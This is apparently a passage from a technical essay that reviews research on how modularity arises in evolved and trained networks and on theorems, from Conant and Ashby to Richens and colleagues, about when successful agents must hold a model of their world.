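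If the matrix starts at the best solution to the first goal, *a* = *b* = 1/2, and the goal then switches, the second goal quickly pulls the difference up to 1 while the sum barely moves from 1. This brings the matrix to *a* = 1, *b* = 0. After that, each goal corrects the drift that occurs under the other, as long as the switches come often enough. Kashtan and colleagues prove that the pattern holds with any number of inputs. Under a fixed goal, the time to converge grows as 1/ε, while under alternating modular goals it doesn't depend significantly on ε. If the goals stop alternating, the slow drift resumes and the modularity fades, also over a time of about 1/ε.

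The modular matrix is never the best one for the current goal, so it would disappear if the goal stayed fixed. In a three-input example, its penalty is 5ε, compared with 3.7ε for the best non-modular matrix. Kashtan and colleagues see a parallel in bacteria. Those that live inside other cells, where the environment is fairly constant, seem to have less modular metabolic networks than those that live in soil.

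Switching between goals narrows the choice of matrix in the model, because many matrices satisfy each goal but only one satisfies both. The delivery robot's second client similarly ruled out models that had satisfied the first. Whether the remaining matrix is modular depends on the goals. Suppose the second goal required a first output of 0.4 instead of 1. The equations would then be *a* + *b* = 1 and *a* − *b* = 0.4, and evolution would converge just as fast on *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3, which isn't modular. Kashtan and colleagues mention such cases as exceptions. With more inputs, two randomly chosen goals usually have no common solution, and the matrix stays between the two goals' solutions and satisfies neither goal well.

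In the model, a single matrix can satisfy both goals because they concern different inputs, whereas no fixed circuit can satisfy both AND and OR, which require different answers to the same input. Kashtan and colleagues therefore also study goals whose modular solutions differ slightly. With these goals, the matrix first becomes modular and then moves back and forth between the two solutions as the goal changes.

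### Modules without changing goals

Clune and colleagues asked whether goals need to vary at all. They evolved networks for the retina task under the fixed goal of detecting both objects. In one condition, selection favoured only performance. In the other, it also favoured low connection costs, measured as the summed squared length of the links, but these costs counted only 25% of the time. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks per generation.

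They also tested how fast the networks adapted to a new goal, using only networks that already solved their original task perfectly. They switched each network's goal once, either from AND to OR or from OR to AND.

| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median *Q* | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with nodes that perfectly answer each half of the problem | 0% | 39% |
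| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The networks with a connection cost had the modules that Kashtan and Alon attributed to changing goals, even though their goal had stayed the same until then, and they adapted quickly when it later changed. A varying goal is therefore not necessary for modularity, but modularity was highest when Clune and colleagues combined a varying goal with a connection cost.

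This is compatible with the 2009 model, in which a penalty pushed the matrix away from the modular solution, because that penalty favours weaker links rather than fewer links. It is based on the square of each entry, so two entries of 1/2 are penalised less than a single entry of 1. A penalty for each link would instead favour the modular solution, which uses one link where the other solution uses two.

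Clune and colleagues searched the possible networks and found perfect solutions at almost every combination of modularity and connection cost, so selection for performance alone doesn't favor modular ones. Most of the perfect solutions with the lowest connection cost are modular, however, which helps explain the result. Adding a connection cost also increased modularity, though by less, on a task that doesn't divide into parts (reporting whether any four pixels were on). A high *Q* therefore doesn't prove that a network has found the structure of its task. The left-right split is better evidence, and it was missing from 44% of the runs.

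*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the finding to tasks with sub-tasks inside sub-tasks. Networks evolved a matching hierarchy of modules only with a connection cost, and they adapted to new environments faster than networks evolved without one.

The way mutations change a network can have a similar effect. Most simulations mutate a link by adding a random number to its strength. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, argue that real mutations are closer to multiplying the strength by one. Adding or subtracting 0.1 turns a link with a strength of 0.01 into a substantial link of 0.11 or −0.09. Multiplying it by 1.1 or 0.9 leaves it at 0.011 or 0.009, so a link that has become negligible tends to stay negligible.

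They tested both rules on pairs of matrices whose product had to equal a target matrix. Even when the target is perfectly modular, infinitely many pairs produce it, and almost all of them are tangled. Adding random numbers led to tangled pairs, while multiplying by them led to modular pairs that fitted the target equally well, even though the goal never changed. Multiplying worked only if selection wasn't too strict, because the matrices sometimes had to get slightly worse before they became modular.

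Espinosa-Soto and Wagner suggested another cause, which is closer to our question because it involves several goals. They simulated networks of genes that switch one another on and off until the pattern of activity settles. For 500 generations, selection favoured networks that settled into one particular pattern. For the next 1,500, it favoured networks that settled into that pattern from one set of starting conditions and into a second pattern from another, as the same genome does in different parts of a body. The two patterns required the same activity from five of the ten genes and different activity from the other five.

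Modularity rose in most of 200 populations. The networks tended to split into one module with the constant genes and another with the genes that switched. Modularity rose again when selection added a third pattern, and in a longer run it stayed high for at least another 10,000 generations. When every gene had to switch, networks still evolved to produce both patterns, but modularity did not rise. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner conclude that selection removes links between the two groups because these links either disturb the genes that should stay constant or hold back those that should change.

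In this experiment the network has to meet both demands throughout, and its starting conditions determine which one applies. This makes it more like a goal-conditioned agent than the circuits are, because they lose the ability to compute AND while the goal is OR. The split between the parts that stay constant and the parts that change is also the kind we would hope to find between an agent's beliefs and its goals. But these parts are outputs. The constant genes don't hold information about anything, and they stay the same because selection required the same behaviour from them in both settings.

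*On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* (Espinosa-Soto, 2018) later considered this explanation alongside a rival, that modules result from *sparseness*, the scarcity of links. Connection costs and multiplying mutations both fit the rival explanation, since they remove links regardless of how many goals the network serves. So if an animal or a trained network is modular, we can't conclude that varied goals made it so.

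### A failed replication

CallumMcDougall (2022), in *Selection Theorems*, collects the work of a team that studied this question at the AI Safety Camp, mentored by John Wentworth. The team wanted to know what makes learned systems modular, partly because they hoped an agent's goals might form a module separate from its world model.

They first defined a change of goal as modular if some network does well on the old goal, some network does well on the new one, and the two differ only in a single module. If that module holds a tenth of the parameters, adapting to the change means searching a tenth as many dimensions, which should be much faster. A reader objected that large networks often need only a small part of their parameters for a given task. Changing that part and leaving the idle parameters alone could turn a solution to one task into a solution to a completely unrelated one, so nearly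 every change would count as modular.

The team also tried to reproduce the retina experiment and failed. Their networks evolved to be non-modular under alternating goals, just as they did under a fixed one, across many mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They hadn't copied the original procedure exactly, and used a simpler way of choosing parents in particular, but they argued that a general effect shouldn't depend on such details. They didn't test the logic circuits.

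This counts against the 2005 result but doesn't overturn it. Clune and colleagues did get modular networks from alternating goals on the same task, with mutations modelled closely on Kashtan and Alon's. Friedlander and colleagues, whose group includes Alon, say that modularly varying goals produced modularity for a range of parameters but not for all. These results suggest that the effect exists but is fragile. A claim that a very different training process would produce the same effect needs direct evidence from that process.

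The team had two explanations for their failure. One was that their algorithm couldn't find the modular solutions. The other was that repeatedly switching between the same two goals selects for networks that are good at that switch, and that some non-modular networks are better at it than any modular one. Clune's networks were given the new goal only once, so they couldn't specialise in this way.

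If the second explanation is right, the remedy is to vary the goals more. The team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set that shares the same sub-goals, and never repeating one. A tangled network that suits one particular switch between goals would then be of no use. Similarly, in the repair contracts example, separate habits were a good option as long as the list of contracts was short.

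A reader of the proposal tried a small version of it with *gradient descent*, the standard way to train neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error. The network saw two handwritten digits side by side. In one condition, it always had to predict their sum. In the other, it had to predict a weighted sum whose coefficients changed during training and were never given to it as input. Both conditions used the plain sum for the last 10 of 100 passes through the data.

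The experimenter then replaced one digit and measured how much the network's internal activity changed, relative to the activity's size. If each digit had its own module, activity in half of the network should hardly change. The average change was about 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals, over roughly four runs each. This was about a fifth lower, as predicted. But the varying goals sometimes stopped the network from learning anything, and the experimenter had doubts about the measure.

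### Penalties in larger networks

More recent work with gradient descent has focused on penalties rather than on switching goals. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five tasks at once. Each network had to calculate *a* + *b*, *ab*, *a*², *b*² and *a*(*a* + *b*) from two numbers *a* and *b*, with a separate block of outputs for each task. They trained some of the networks with a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which drives many weights to zero.

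Shi and colleagues silenced weights one at a time and measured how much worse each of the five answers became. Their score is higher when the important weights each matter to fewer tasks. For the last block of weights between hidden layers, a faster estimate of the same effects gave a median score of 0.277 with no penalty, 0.481 with a mild penalty, and 0.883 with a penalty five times stronger. The first block of weights stayed comparatively unspecialised whatever the penalty.

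All of these networks had the same five tasks, and those without a penalty specialised only weakly. The separate output blocks might cause some specialisation in the last layers, but the networks without a penalty had those blocks too. A penalty on the squares of the weights also worked less well. We would expect this from the 2009 model, because such a penalty favours many weak links over a few strong ones.

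Shi and colleagues also found that the weights serving one task still performed it reasonably well when extracted from the network. They then connected such parts in new ways, without any retraining, to rebuild a composite calculation that the network had learned. This resembles what Kashtan and Alon saw after a change of goal, except that here the experimenters did the rewiring.

Other penalties have similar effects. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) produces modules with a penalty inspired by random noise. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) penalises connections in reinforcement learning agents that navigate simple worlds. As the penalty increased, separate modules emerged for movement along the two axes. As it increased further, the networks relied more and more on information about the goal,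 until they used nothing else, and eventually their performance collapsed.

That last result is a reason for concern about using a connection cost to get a world model. A connection cost removes connections that improve performance by less than the penalty for keeping them. It can separate facts from goals when both are useful, but it can also remove facts that are only occasionally useful, and an accurate general world model contains many of those.

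Penalties may not be necessary either. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a brain's modules might come entirely from its need to save energy, not from the tasks it performs. Artificial networks have no such metabolic need, so the paper takes the modularity of language models as evidence that optimising for performance can be enough to produce modules.

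Whether a network counts as modular can depend on whether we examine single units or combinations of units. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) examines networks trained on eleven tasks like those neuroscientists give to animals. In one type of network, only 30% of the units specialised in one of two tasks that have no computation in common, and most contributed about equally to both. Yet the two tasks used separate combinations of units, so the network was modular in a way that inspecting single units would miss. *Q* would probably miss it too, because it assigns each unit to one module. Some of the tangled networks in the older experiments may therefore have had more order than their scores suggest.

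### Parts of tasks and parts of the world

The circuit that evolved under alternating goals partly resembles the repair agent that keeps one estimate for all its contracts. The circuit's first module detects whether *x* and *y* differ, a fact that both goals depend on and neither distorts. The final module then uses that fact as the current goal requires. This separation of facts from goals evolved without any instruction to produce it, which the frog simulations could not show.

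However, the circuit represents that fact because Kashtan and Alon wrote both goals in terms of it. If they had built the goals from *x* XOR *w* and *y* XOR *z*, the modules would presumably have formed around those pairs, even though the inputs, which make up this circuit's whole world, would have been the same. Kashtan and colleagues describe the modularity of evolved structures as an internal representation of modularity in the world, but in their model the blocks of the matrix mirror the correlations between inputs and outputs that the goals require. The network's modules therefore match the way the world divides up only if the goals do.

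The circuit and the retina network also have nothing to predict. The retina task presents all 256 possible patterns whatever the network answers, so its answers don't affect its later inputs and there is no transition function to learn. A module that detects an object on the left is at most part of a perceptual system.

The AI Safety Camp team sketched an experiment that would come closer. An agent would move around a two-dimensional world with a changing objective, and every objective would require the same navigation skills. The setup might also include a connection cost. The team hoped the agent would develop a distinct module for the objective, but called the idea vague and many months away at best. The shared sub-goal could include knowledge of where each move leads, which is part of a transition function. It could also be only a skill that doesn't require this knowledge. In an open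 field, for example, a module that always steers toward the target works for every destination without predicting where a step will take the agent.

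## When must an agent's memory hold a full picture of the world?

*Selection theorems* apply to any system that performs well by a given standard, however it came about, so they are more general than experiments on particular networks evolved under a particular procedure. In September 2021, John Wentworth proposed a research programme to find such theorems. He wanted to know what kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or market competition would favour across a broad class of environments, including what form the agents' goals and world models would take.

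Some results of this type are much older. Nayebi mentions the classical theorems of decision theory, which show that anyone whose choices satisfy certain axioms behaves as if maximising expected *utility*, a number that measures how good an outcome is. The best-known result about models is the *good regulator theorem*, which Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in 1970.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

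Conant and Ashby's full claim was that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be isomorphic to the system it regulates, meaning the two have the same structure.

In Conant and Ashby's setup, a regulator sees the state of a system and responds, and the state and response together determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if the outcome varies as little as possible. They measured variation by *entropy*, which is the sum of *p* log(1/*p*) over the outcomes, where *p* is each outcome's probability. With base-2 logarithms, an outcome that is always the same has an entropy of 0 bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit.

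Suppose cold, mild and hot days are equally common. Heating on cold days, doing nothing on mild days and cooling on hot days all bring a room to 20°C. If a regulator heats on cold days only with probability 1/2, and otherwise leaves the room at 10°C, the room is at 20°C with probability 5/6 and at 10°C with probability 1/6, so the entropy of its temperature is 0.65 bits. If the regulator always heats on cold days, the entropy is 0.

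The proof generalises this example. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes, it could instead always choose the response whose outcome is more common overall. This shifts probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one, which lowers the entropy. So in any given state, the best regulator uses only responses that lead to the same outcome. It could still choose at random between those responses, but Conant and Ashby exclude this as unnecessary complexity. The remaining regulators always respond to the same state in the same way.

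That is all the proof requires of a "model" of the system. The regulator can copy a very complicated state to its output, if copying is the best response. It can even ignore the state. If a cellar stays at 12°C in all weather as long as nobody touches the heating, the best regulator does nothing, and it still counts as a model of the weather. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 177°C would count as a perfect regulator.

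*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* adds that Conant and Ashby introduced a regulator that has to work from information about the system, but then gave it the system's state directly in their mathematics, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

Recent papers nonetheless still discuss the claim in the theorem's title. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) argues that the theorem doesn't support machine consciousness, but accepts that regulation requires an internal model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) is more sceptical, and says that the theorem's premises are highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

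### Regulators with partial information

Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator only evidence about the state, and requires it to maximise expected utility instead of minimising entropy. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the same response is best for both. Responding differently would add unnecessary complexity, so the simplest optimal regulator's response depends on the evidence only through the posterior.

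Wentworth wasn't sure that this also held for entropy, because the regulator's best response to one piece of evidence can then depend on its response to another. If a regulator keeps a room at exactly 20°C for half the year and exactly 25°C for the other half, the temperature's entropy is 0 within each half but 1 bit over the whole year.

Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (January 2025) shows that the result does hold for entropy. If the regulator mixes two responses to one piece of evidence, and its responses to all other evidence stay fixed, the overall distribution of outcomes is a mixture of the two distributions that the pure responses would produce. A mixture's entropy is never lower than the weighted average of its parts' entropies, so at least one pure response gives entropy no higher than the mixture's, and strictly lower unless both responses lead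 to the same distribution. The same reasoning applies to two pieces of evidence with the same posterior, because responding to them differently has the same effect as mixing.

Harwood calls these results behavioural because even a lookup table that lists a response for every possible piece of evidence would satisfy them.

### Remembering for an unknown game

Wentworth's main theorem does say something about the inside of the agent. It has four steps:

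1. The agent receives early data, *X*, which carries information about the state of the world.
2. It stores a summary of that data in its memory, *M*, and loses access to the rest.
3. It receives later information, *Y*, which determines which game it is playing, meaning how its choice and the state of the world will translate into utility.
4. It makes its choice using only *M* and *Y*.

The agent must play optimally while keeping as little information in its memory as possible. It doesn't know which game is coming when it fills its memory, so it has to keep whatever any of the possible games might require.

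In a variant of the repair example, the agent inspects a machine in the morning and learns the terms of its contract in the afternoon. After the inspection, the probability of a fault is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. As before, each contract has a threshold, and the agent should repair the machine if the probability is above it.

| Probability of a fault | Contract with threshold 0.4 | Contract with threshold 0.6 |
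|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Leave | Leave |
| 0.5 | Repair | Leave |
| 0.8 | Repair | Repair |

If the only possible contract has a threshold of 0.4, the agent needs a memory with two values, one for 0.2 and one shared by 0.5 and 0.8. If the contract could also have a threshold of 0.6, the memory needs three values, because 0.5 and 0.8 now require different choices in one of the games. If the three probabilities are equally common, the information in the memory rises from 0.92 bits to 1.58 bits.

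The agent never needs a fourth value. A loud rattle in a new machine and a faint rattle in an old one might both leave the probability at 0.5. The agent should then make the same choice for both machines under every contract, so remembering which rattle it heard would waste memory.

Wentworth's general result assumes a *sufficiently rich set of games*, meaning that for any two possible observations with different posteriors, at least one game has a different optimal choice under each posterior. To keep the proof short, we also assume that the optimal choice is always unique and that every observation and game has some chance of occurring.

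First, suppose two observations have the same posterior. The game depends on the state of the world and not directly on the observation, so each choice has the same expected utility after both. In any given game, the same choice is therefore optimal after either observation. The memory can merge the two observations without lowering expected utility, and the smallest memory does.

If two observations have different posteriors, then by the richness assumption some game requires a different choice after each. If the agent's memory had the same value for both, the agent would act the same way after both in that game and would sometimes choose wrongly. An optimal agent's memory must therefore have different values for the two observations.

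The smallest memory that allows optimal play therefore has exactly one value for each posterior. Wentworth calls such a memory isomorphic to the posterior. The agent can use any labels for the values, such as red, green and blue for the three probabilities.

### What each premise contributes

The theorem gives the most direct support so far to the idea that many goals lead to one picture of the world. But it assumes that the agent learns its goal only after making its observations. If the repair agent learns its contract before it inspects the machine, it can write down "repair" or "leave" and forget everything else, however many contracts it has served in the past. The same is true of a goal-conditioned agent that receives its goal at the start. The theorem also assumes that the agent can't return to the early data when it makes its choice. If it can listen to the machine again, it doesn't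 have to remember anything.

The agent summarises its evidence because it must keep its memory small. Without that constraint, it could record every sound the machine made and work out the answer in the afternoon. The recording would contain enough information to calculate the posterior, along with a lot of irrelevant detail, but the agent would not yet have turned any of it into a belief. A large neural network may have enough room to store its evidence this way.

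Exact optimality can also require memory that barely improves performance. Suppose the contract with a threshold of 0.6 turns up once in a thousand jobs, and the morning's evidence leaves the probability at 0.5 a third of the time. With stakes that add up to 10, as before, a needless repair at 0.5 loses 1 on average, so an agent with only two memory values would lose about 0.0003 per job. Wentworth's theorem still requires the third value, because it minimizes memory only among optimal agents. A training process that traded performance against memory could easily drop it.

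Whether the games are rich enough depends on which posteriors can occur. Two contracts were enough to tell three probabilities apart. If the evidence could leave the probability anywhere between 0 and 1, no finite list of thresholds could separate every possible value, just as the nine contracts couldn't separate 0.61 from 0.69. The games must also cover every aspect of the world that the posterior describes. The delivery robot, for example, didn't need to tell the two depots apart until it had a second client.

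Even when all the premises hold, the memory may not contain the probabilities. In a second factory, the evidence might leave the probability of a fault at 0.1, 0.45 or 0.9. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the optimal agent there has the same three memory values and makes the same choices as the agent in the first factory. The memory distinguishes all the cases it needs to, but someone who examined the agent without knowing which factory it was in couldn't tell whether the middle value meant 0.45 or 0.5.

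The memory could also be a list of plans. For the middle value, the agent could store "repair under the first contract, leave under the second" and never estimate a probability. The proof uses such lists, showing that each posterior has its own list of best choices and that each list needs its own memory value. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* similarly objects that an agent has to model only the utility of its options, not the environment that produces that utility. This would explain why reinforcement learning works without an explicit world model. Wentworth replied that he totally agreed with this view of the original theorem and at least somewhat agreed with it for his own version.

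The theorem describes the smallest memory a perfect player can have, but training produces imperfect players whose memories are usually larger than they need to be. The theorem therefore does not show that neural networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use models of their environments, though one enthusiastic reader of his essay took it to show this.

### Agents that are nearly optimal

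Nayebi asks what still holds if the agent only has low average regret. He gives the agent a sequence of actions and a possible result, and it bets on whether the result will follow. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of winning falls short of the best possible chance.

Suppose the evidence leaves the probability of a fault at either 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent bets on whether opening the machine will reveal one. The right bet wins 80% of the time in either case. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish the two cases, it has to bet the same way in both. Always betting on a fault wins 80% of the time in one case and 20% in the other. Its regret, as a fraction of the best win rate, is then 0 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, or 0.375 on average. Betting at random leaves this average unchanged, because any gain in one case is offset by an equal loss in the other.

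In general, suppose the memory merges pairs of histories that require opposite bets, and that the right bet wins with a probability of at least 1/2 + γ in each. Let *q* be the share of evaluations in which the agent faces such a pair and a bet that exposes the mistake. Nayebi proves that its average regret is then at least

*q* × 2γ/(1 + 2γ).

With γ = 0.3, the fraction is 0.375, as in the example. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 can therefore merge such pairs in at most about 2.7% of evaluations.

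This result does not assume that the agent plays perfectly or is penalized for using memory. It shows that a competent agent must distinguish certain histories, although it may also distinguish many others unnecessarily. To draw a conclusion about the whole memory, Nayebi has to assume again that it contains no unnecessary distinctions. Under that assumption, if two agents both have regret approaching zero on the same bets, their memories group histories in the same way, though they may label the groups differently.

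However, we can infer little from these bets about how confident the agent is, for the same reason that we could infer little from a single repair contract. Nayebi proves that two environments can have different probabilities but the same best bet on every question.

Adding thresholds solves this, as it did with the contracts. The agent now chooses between betting on the result and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If it faces *K* lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the share it rejects in favour of the bet estimates its probability. Nayebi shows that the average squared error of this estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4*K*²). With ten lotteries and a perfect agent, the typical error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, the limit rises to 0.15, so even a nearly optimal agent could leave an observer quite unsure of its probabilities.

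A theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004 also applies to imperfect agents, and measures what they must know in bits. It compares a policy that can respond to the state of the environment with *blind* policies, whose actions are independent of it. Earplugs are blind in this sense, because they muffle every sound in the same way, while noise-cancelling headphones listen to a sound and produce its opposite. Touchette and Lloyd proved that

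reduction in entropy ≤ best reduction by any blind policy + *I*,

where *I* is the *mutual information* between the state and the action, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Every bit of reduction beyond what a blind policy could achieve therefore requires at least one bit of information about the state.

In one example, a computer picks a string of five binary digits at random. If we guess the string, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The output has an entropy of 5 bits if we make no guess. The best blind guess lowers it to 4.94, seeing the first two digits lets us lower it to 4.64, and seeing all five lets us lower it to 0. The extra information is necessary for these larger reductions but doesn't guarantee them. If we saw all five digits and always guessed their opposites, the entropy would stay at 5 bits.

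Unlike Wentworth's theorem, this one limits every policy, good or bad. But it concerns information in the agent's action, not its memory, and involves only one goal. Having information about the state is also much less than having a model that predicts how the state will change.

### Thermostats, doorstops and detectives

A commenter on Harwood's essay objected that the theorems have little to do with regulation. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room at its set temperature without modelling or learning anything, by responding to the temperature, the outcome it controls. Conant and Ashby's regulator never observes the outcome, and their setup also leaves out time. Harwood replied that the setup is a toy model he studies to understand agents, not to build better thermostats. He added that the theorems describe optimal behaviour, not how an agent learns it.

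Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) address the thermostat in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They work in artificial life, where researchers have built many devices that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their theorem covers agents that act and sense repeatedly. It also defines a model differently, requiring that an observer be able to interpret the agent's states as beliefs that change sensibly as new readings arrive.

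An observer first chooses a *good set*, the set of all combinations of agent state and environment state that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty group of combinations that the system never leaves once inside. Virgo and colleagues call this group a *regulating set*.

Suppose a thermostat must keep a room between 19°C and 21°C. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on at 19 and off at 21. Starting with the heater on at 19, the system goes through "on at 20", "off at 21" and "off at 20" before returning to "on at 19". These four combinations of heater state and temperature are a regulating set.

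The observer can read the thermostat's beliefs from this set. The set pairs "on" with 19 and 20, so when the thermostat is on, it "believes" that the room is at one of those temperatures. It pairs "off" with 20 and 21. If the thermostat is on and reads 21, a reasoner with its belief would conclude that the room is at 21. But the thermostat switches off, and "off" stands for the vaguer belief "20 or 21". Virgo and colleagues allow this forgetting, as long as the new belief doesn't exclude anything the evidence leaves possible. They prove that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can attribute consistent beliefs to it under which it always expects to stay within its goal.

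The theorem covers every good regulator in Virgo and colleagues' deterministic, step-by-step setting, but it requires very little of a model. A doorstop that holds a door open has only one state, so its "belief" never changes. They call this model trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. They don't offer a measure of where other agents fall between the two. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers should always start by building a model.

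These beliefs also depend on the agent's goal. The regulating set has to lie within the good set, so an observer attributes to the thermostat, in each of its states, the belief that the room is between 19°C and 21°C. An observer who assumed a different goal might have to choose a different regulating set, and would then attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat.

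## Does success at many goals require a model of how the world works?

A thermostat has only one goal, so we can infer little about its knowledge from its success. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent succeeds at a wide range of goals, including long ones, an observer can work out the environment's transition function from the agent's choices, to within a known error. The recovered probabilities are those of the real environment, not beliefs the observer has attributed to the agent. The theorem is therefore the strongest theoretical support so far for the idea that succeeding at many goals requires accurate information about the world.

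### The agent and its goals

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and fixed transition probabilities, and that the agent always sees which state it is in. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible events such as breaking a vase.

Goals consist of sub-goals, each of which requires the agent to reach one of a set of states, or take one of a set of actions, now, at the next step, or eventually. A *composite goal* is a sequence of sub-goals to complete in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger. This goal has two alternative sequences of three sub-goals each, so its *depth*, the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence, is 3.

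The agent is goal-conditioned and chooses its actions without randomising. Two numbers describe its competence: the maximum goal depth it can handle, *n*, and its failure rate, δ, which is its regret as a fraction of the best possible performance. For every goal of depth up to *n*, it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

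Let *P* be the true probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can estimate *P* from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If *P* is 0.5 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most 0.1 for goals of depth 51 and at most 0.01 for goals of depth 5,001, so making the estimate ten times as accurate takes goals about a hundred times as long. Long goals can also compensate for frequent failure. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but if it achieves that rate on goals of depth 501, the error is still at most 0.1.

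### How a choice reveals a probability

Suppose the delivery robot comes to a new junction, where going left leads to the north depot with probability 0.7. The robot can always drive back and try again. We offer it two ways to succeed. It can flash its lamp, go left ten times and reach the north depot at most *k* times, or it can sound its horn, go left ten times and reach the north depot more than *k* times.

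The robot can't influence where it ends up after going left. Since the goal has no deadline, it will always get back to the junction after each try. Its chance of success therefore depends only on *P*, *k*, and whether it starts with the lamp or the horn. Choosing the starting action amounts to guessing how often going left will lead north.

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* arrivals | Chance of more than *k* arrivals | Better start |
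|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Horn |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Horn |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Lamp |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Lamp |

If we raise *k* from 0 to 10, a perfect robot switches from the horn to the lamp at *k* = 7. Dividing 7 by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.7 for *P*. This estimate is exact only by chance, because the robot would switch at 7 for any *P* between about 0.65 and 0.74. In general, a perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always within one of *P* times the number of tries.

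Each try adds two sub-goals: going left at the junction, and then arriving or not arriving at the north depot. The starting action adds one more, so ten tries make a goal of depth 21, and a depth of 51 allows 25 tries. With 25 tries, the estimate for a perfect agent is off by at most 1/25, or 0.04. The formula gives a looser bound of 0.1 because it also covers very poor agents.

An imperfect agent has some freedom about when to switch. At *k* = 7, starting with the horn lowers the robot's chance of success from 0.62 to 0.38, a loss of 38%. That loss is too large for a robot with a δ of 0.2, so it must still switch at 7. A robot with a δ of 0.9 could switch anywhere from 5 to 9. But with a hundred tries, even that robot would have to switch between about 64 and 76, because bets further from the true frequency would almost always lose.

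The same goals would reveal whether an agent's model is too optimistic. Eysenbach and colleagues' optimistic model could turn a 0.5 chance of success into 0.75. An agent that relied on it would put the probability of more than 18 successes in 25 tries at 0.56 and bet on that outcome, although the true probability is 0.007.

The observer recovers the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations. With 25 tries, *k* takes 26 values, which makes 52,000 goals. The proof uses only these goals, a tiny fraction of all possible goals of that depth. Richens and colleagues conclude that competence at a set of simple tasks can require enough knowledge, in principle, to plan for any other task in the same environment.

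An agent's policy for a single goal contains too little information to reveal the full transition function. If the agent chooses one of 5 actions in each of 20 states, its policy carries at most about 46 bits, whereas the transition function has 1,900 independent probabilities.

### Immediate goals and rare events

Richens and colleagues also prove that their result does not extend to *myopic* agents, whose goals must all be achieved at the next step. If the delivery robot has one move to reach the north depot, it only needs to know which direction is more likely to take it there. It should go left whether the probabilities for left and right are 0.7 and 0.5 or 0.1 and 0.05.

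The proof uses an extreme case. Suppose every action available in a state has the same effects. All choices are then equally good for any immediate goal, so any pattern of choices is optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects are. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out this case, and so can't put any limit on an individual probability. The observer learns which action is at least as likely as the others to produce a given outcome, but not how likely it is to do so.

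This exemption depends on the goals being all-or-nothing. The nine repair contracts were also immediate decisions, but they narrowed down the agent's estimate because their known stakes gave a scale for measuring it. The goals in the theorem have no stakes, so the scale comes from the count of successes over many tries. An agent with immediate goals may therefore still need accurate probabilities if its payoffs vary enough.

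Even agents with long goals can be ignorant of rare events. Suppose that going left tips the robot into a ditch 1% of the time, and that it can climb out again. The probability of no accidents in 25 tries is 0.78, so a perfect robot bets on no accidents, just as it would if it thought accidents were impossible. The two beliefs lead to different bets only from 69 tries onward (goals of depth 139), when at least one accident becomes more likely than not.

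The error formula allows for this because it limits the absolute error, and treating a probability of 0.01 as zero is an error of only 0.01. Richens and colleagues infer that agents with short horizons or imperfect performance need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. But the robot's owner may want it to know about rare accidents.

### Testing the method on agents with a known model

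Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. The agents then had to choose between making a transition happen many times in a row and making it fail to happen many times in a row. The average errors in the recovered probabilities included the following:

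| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

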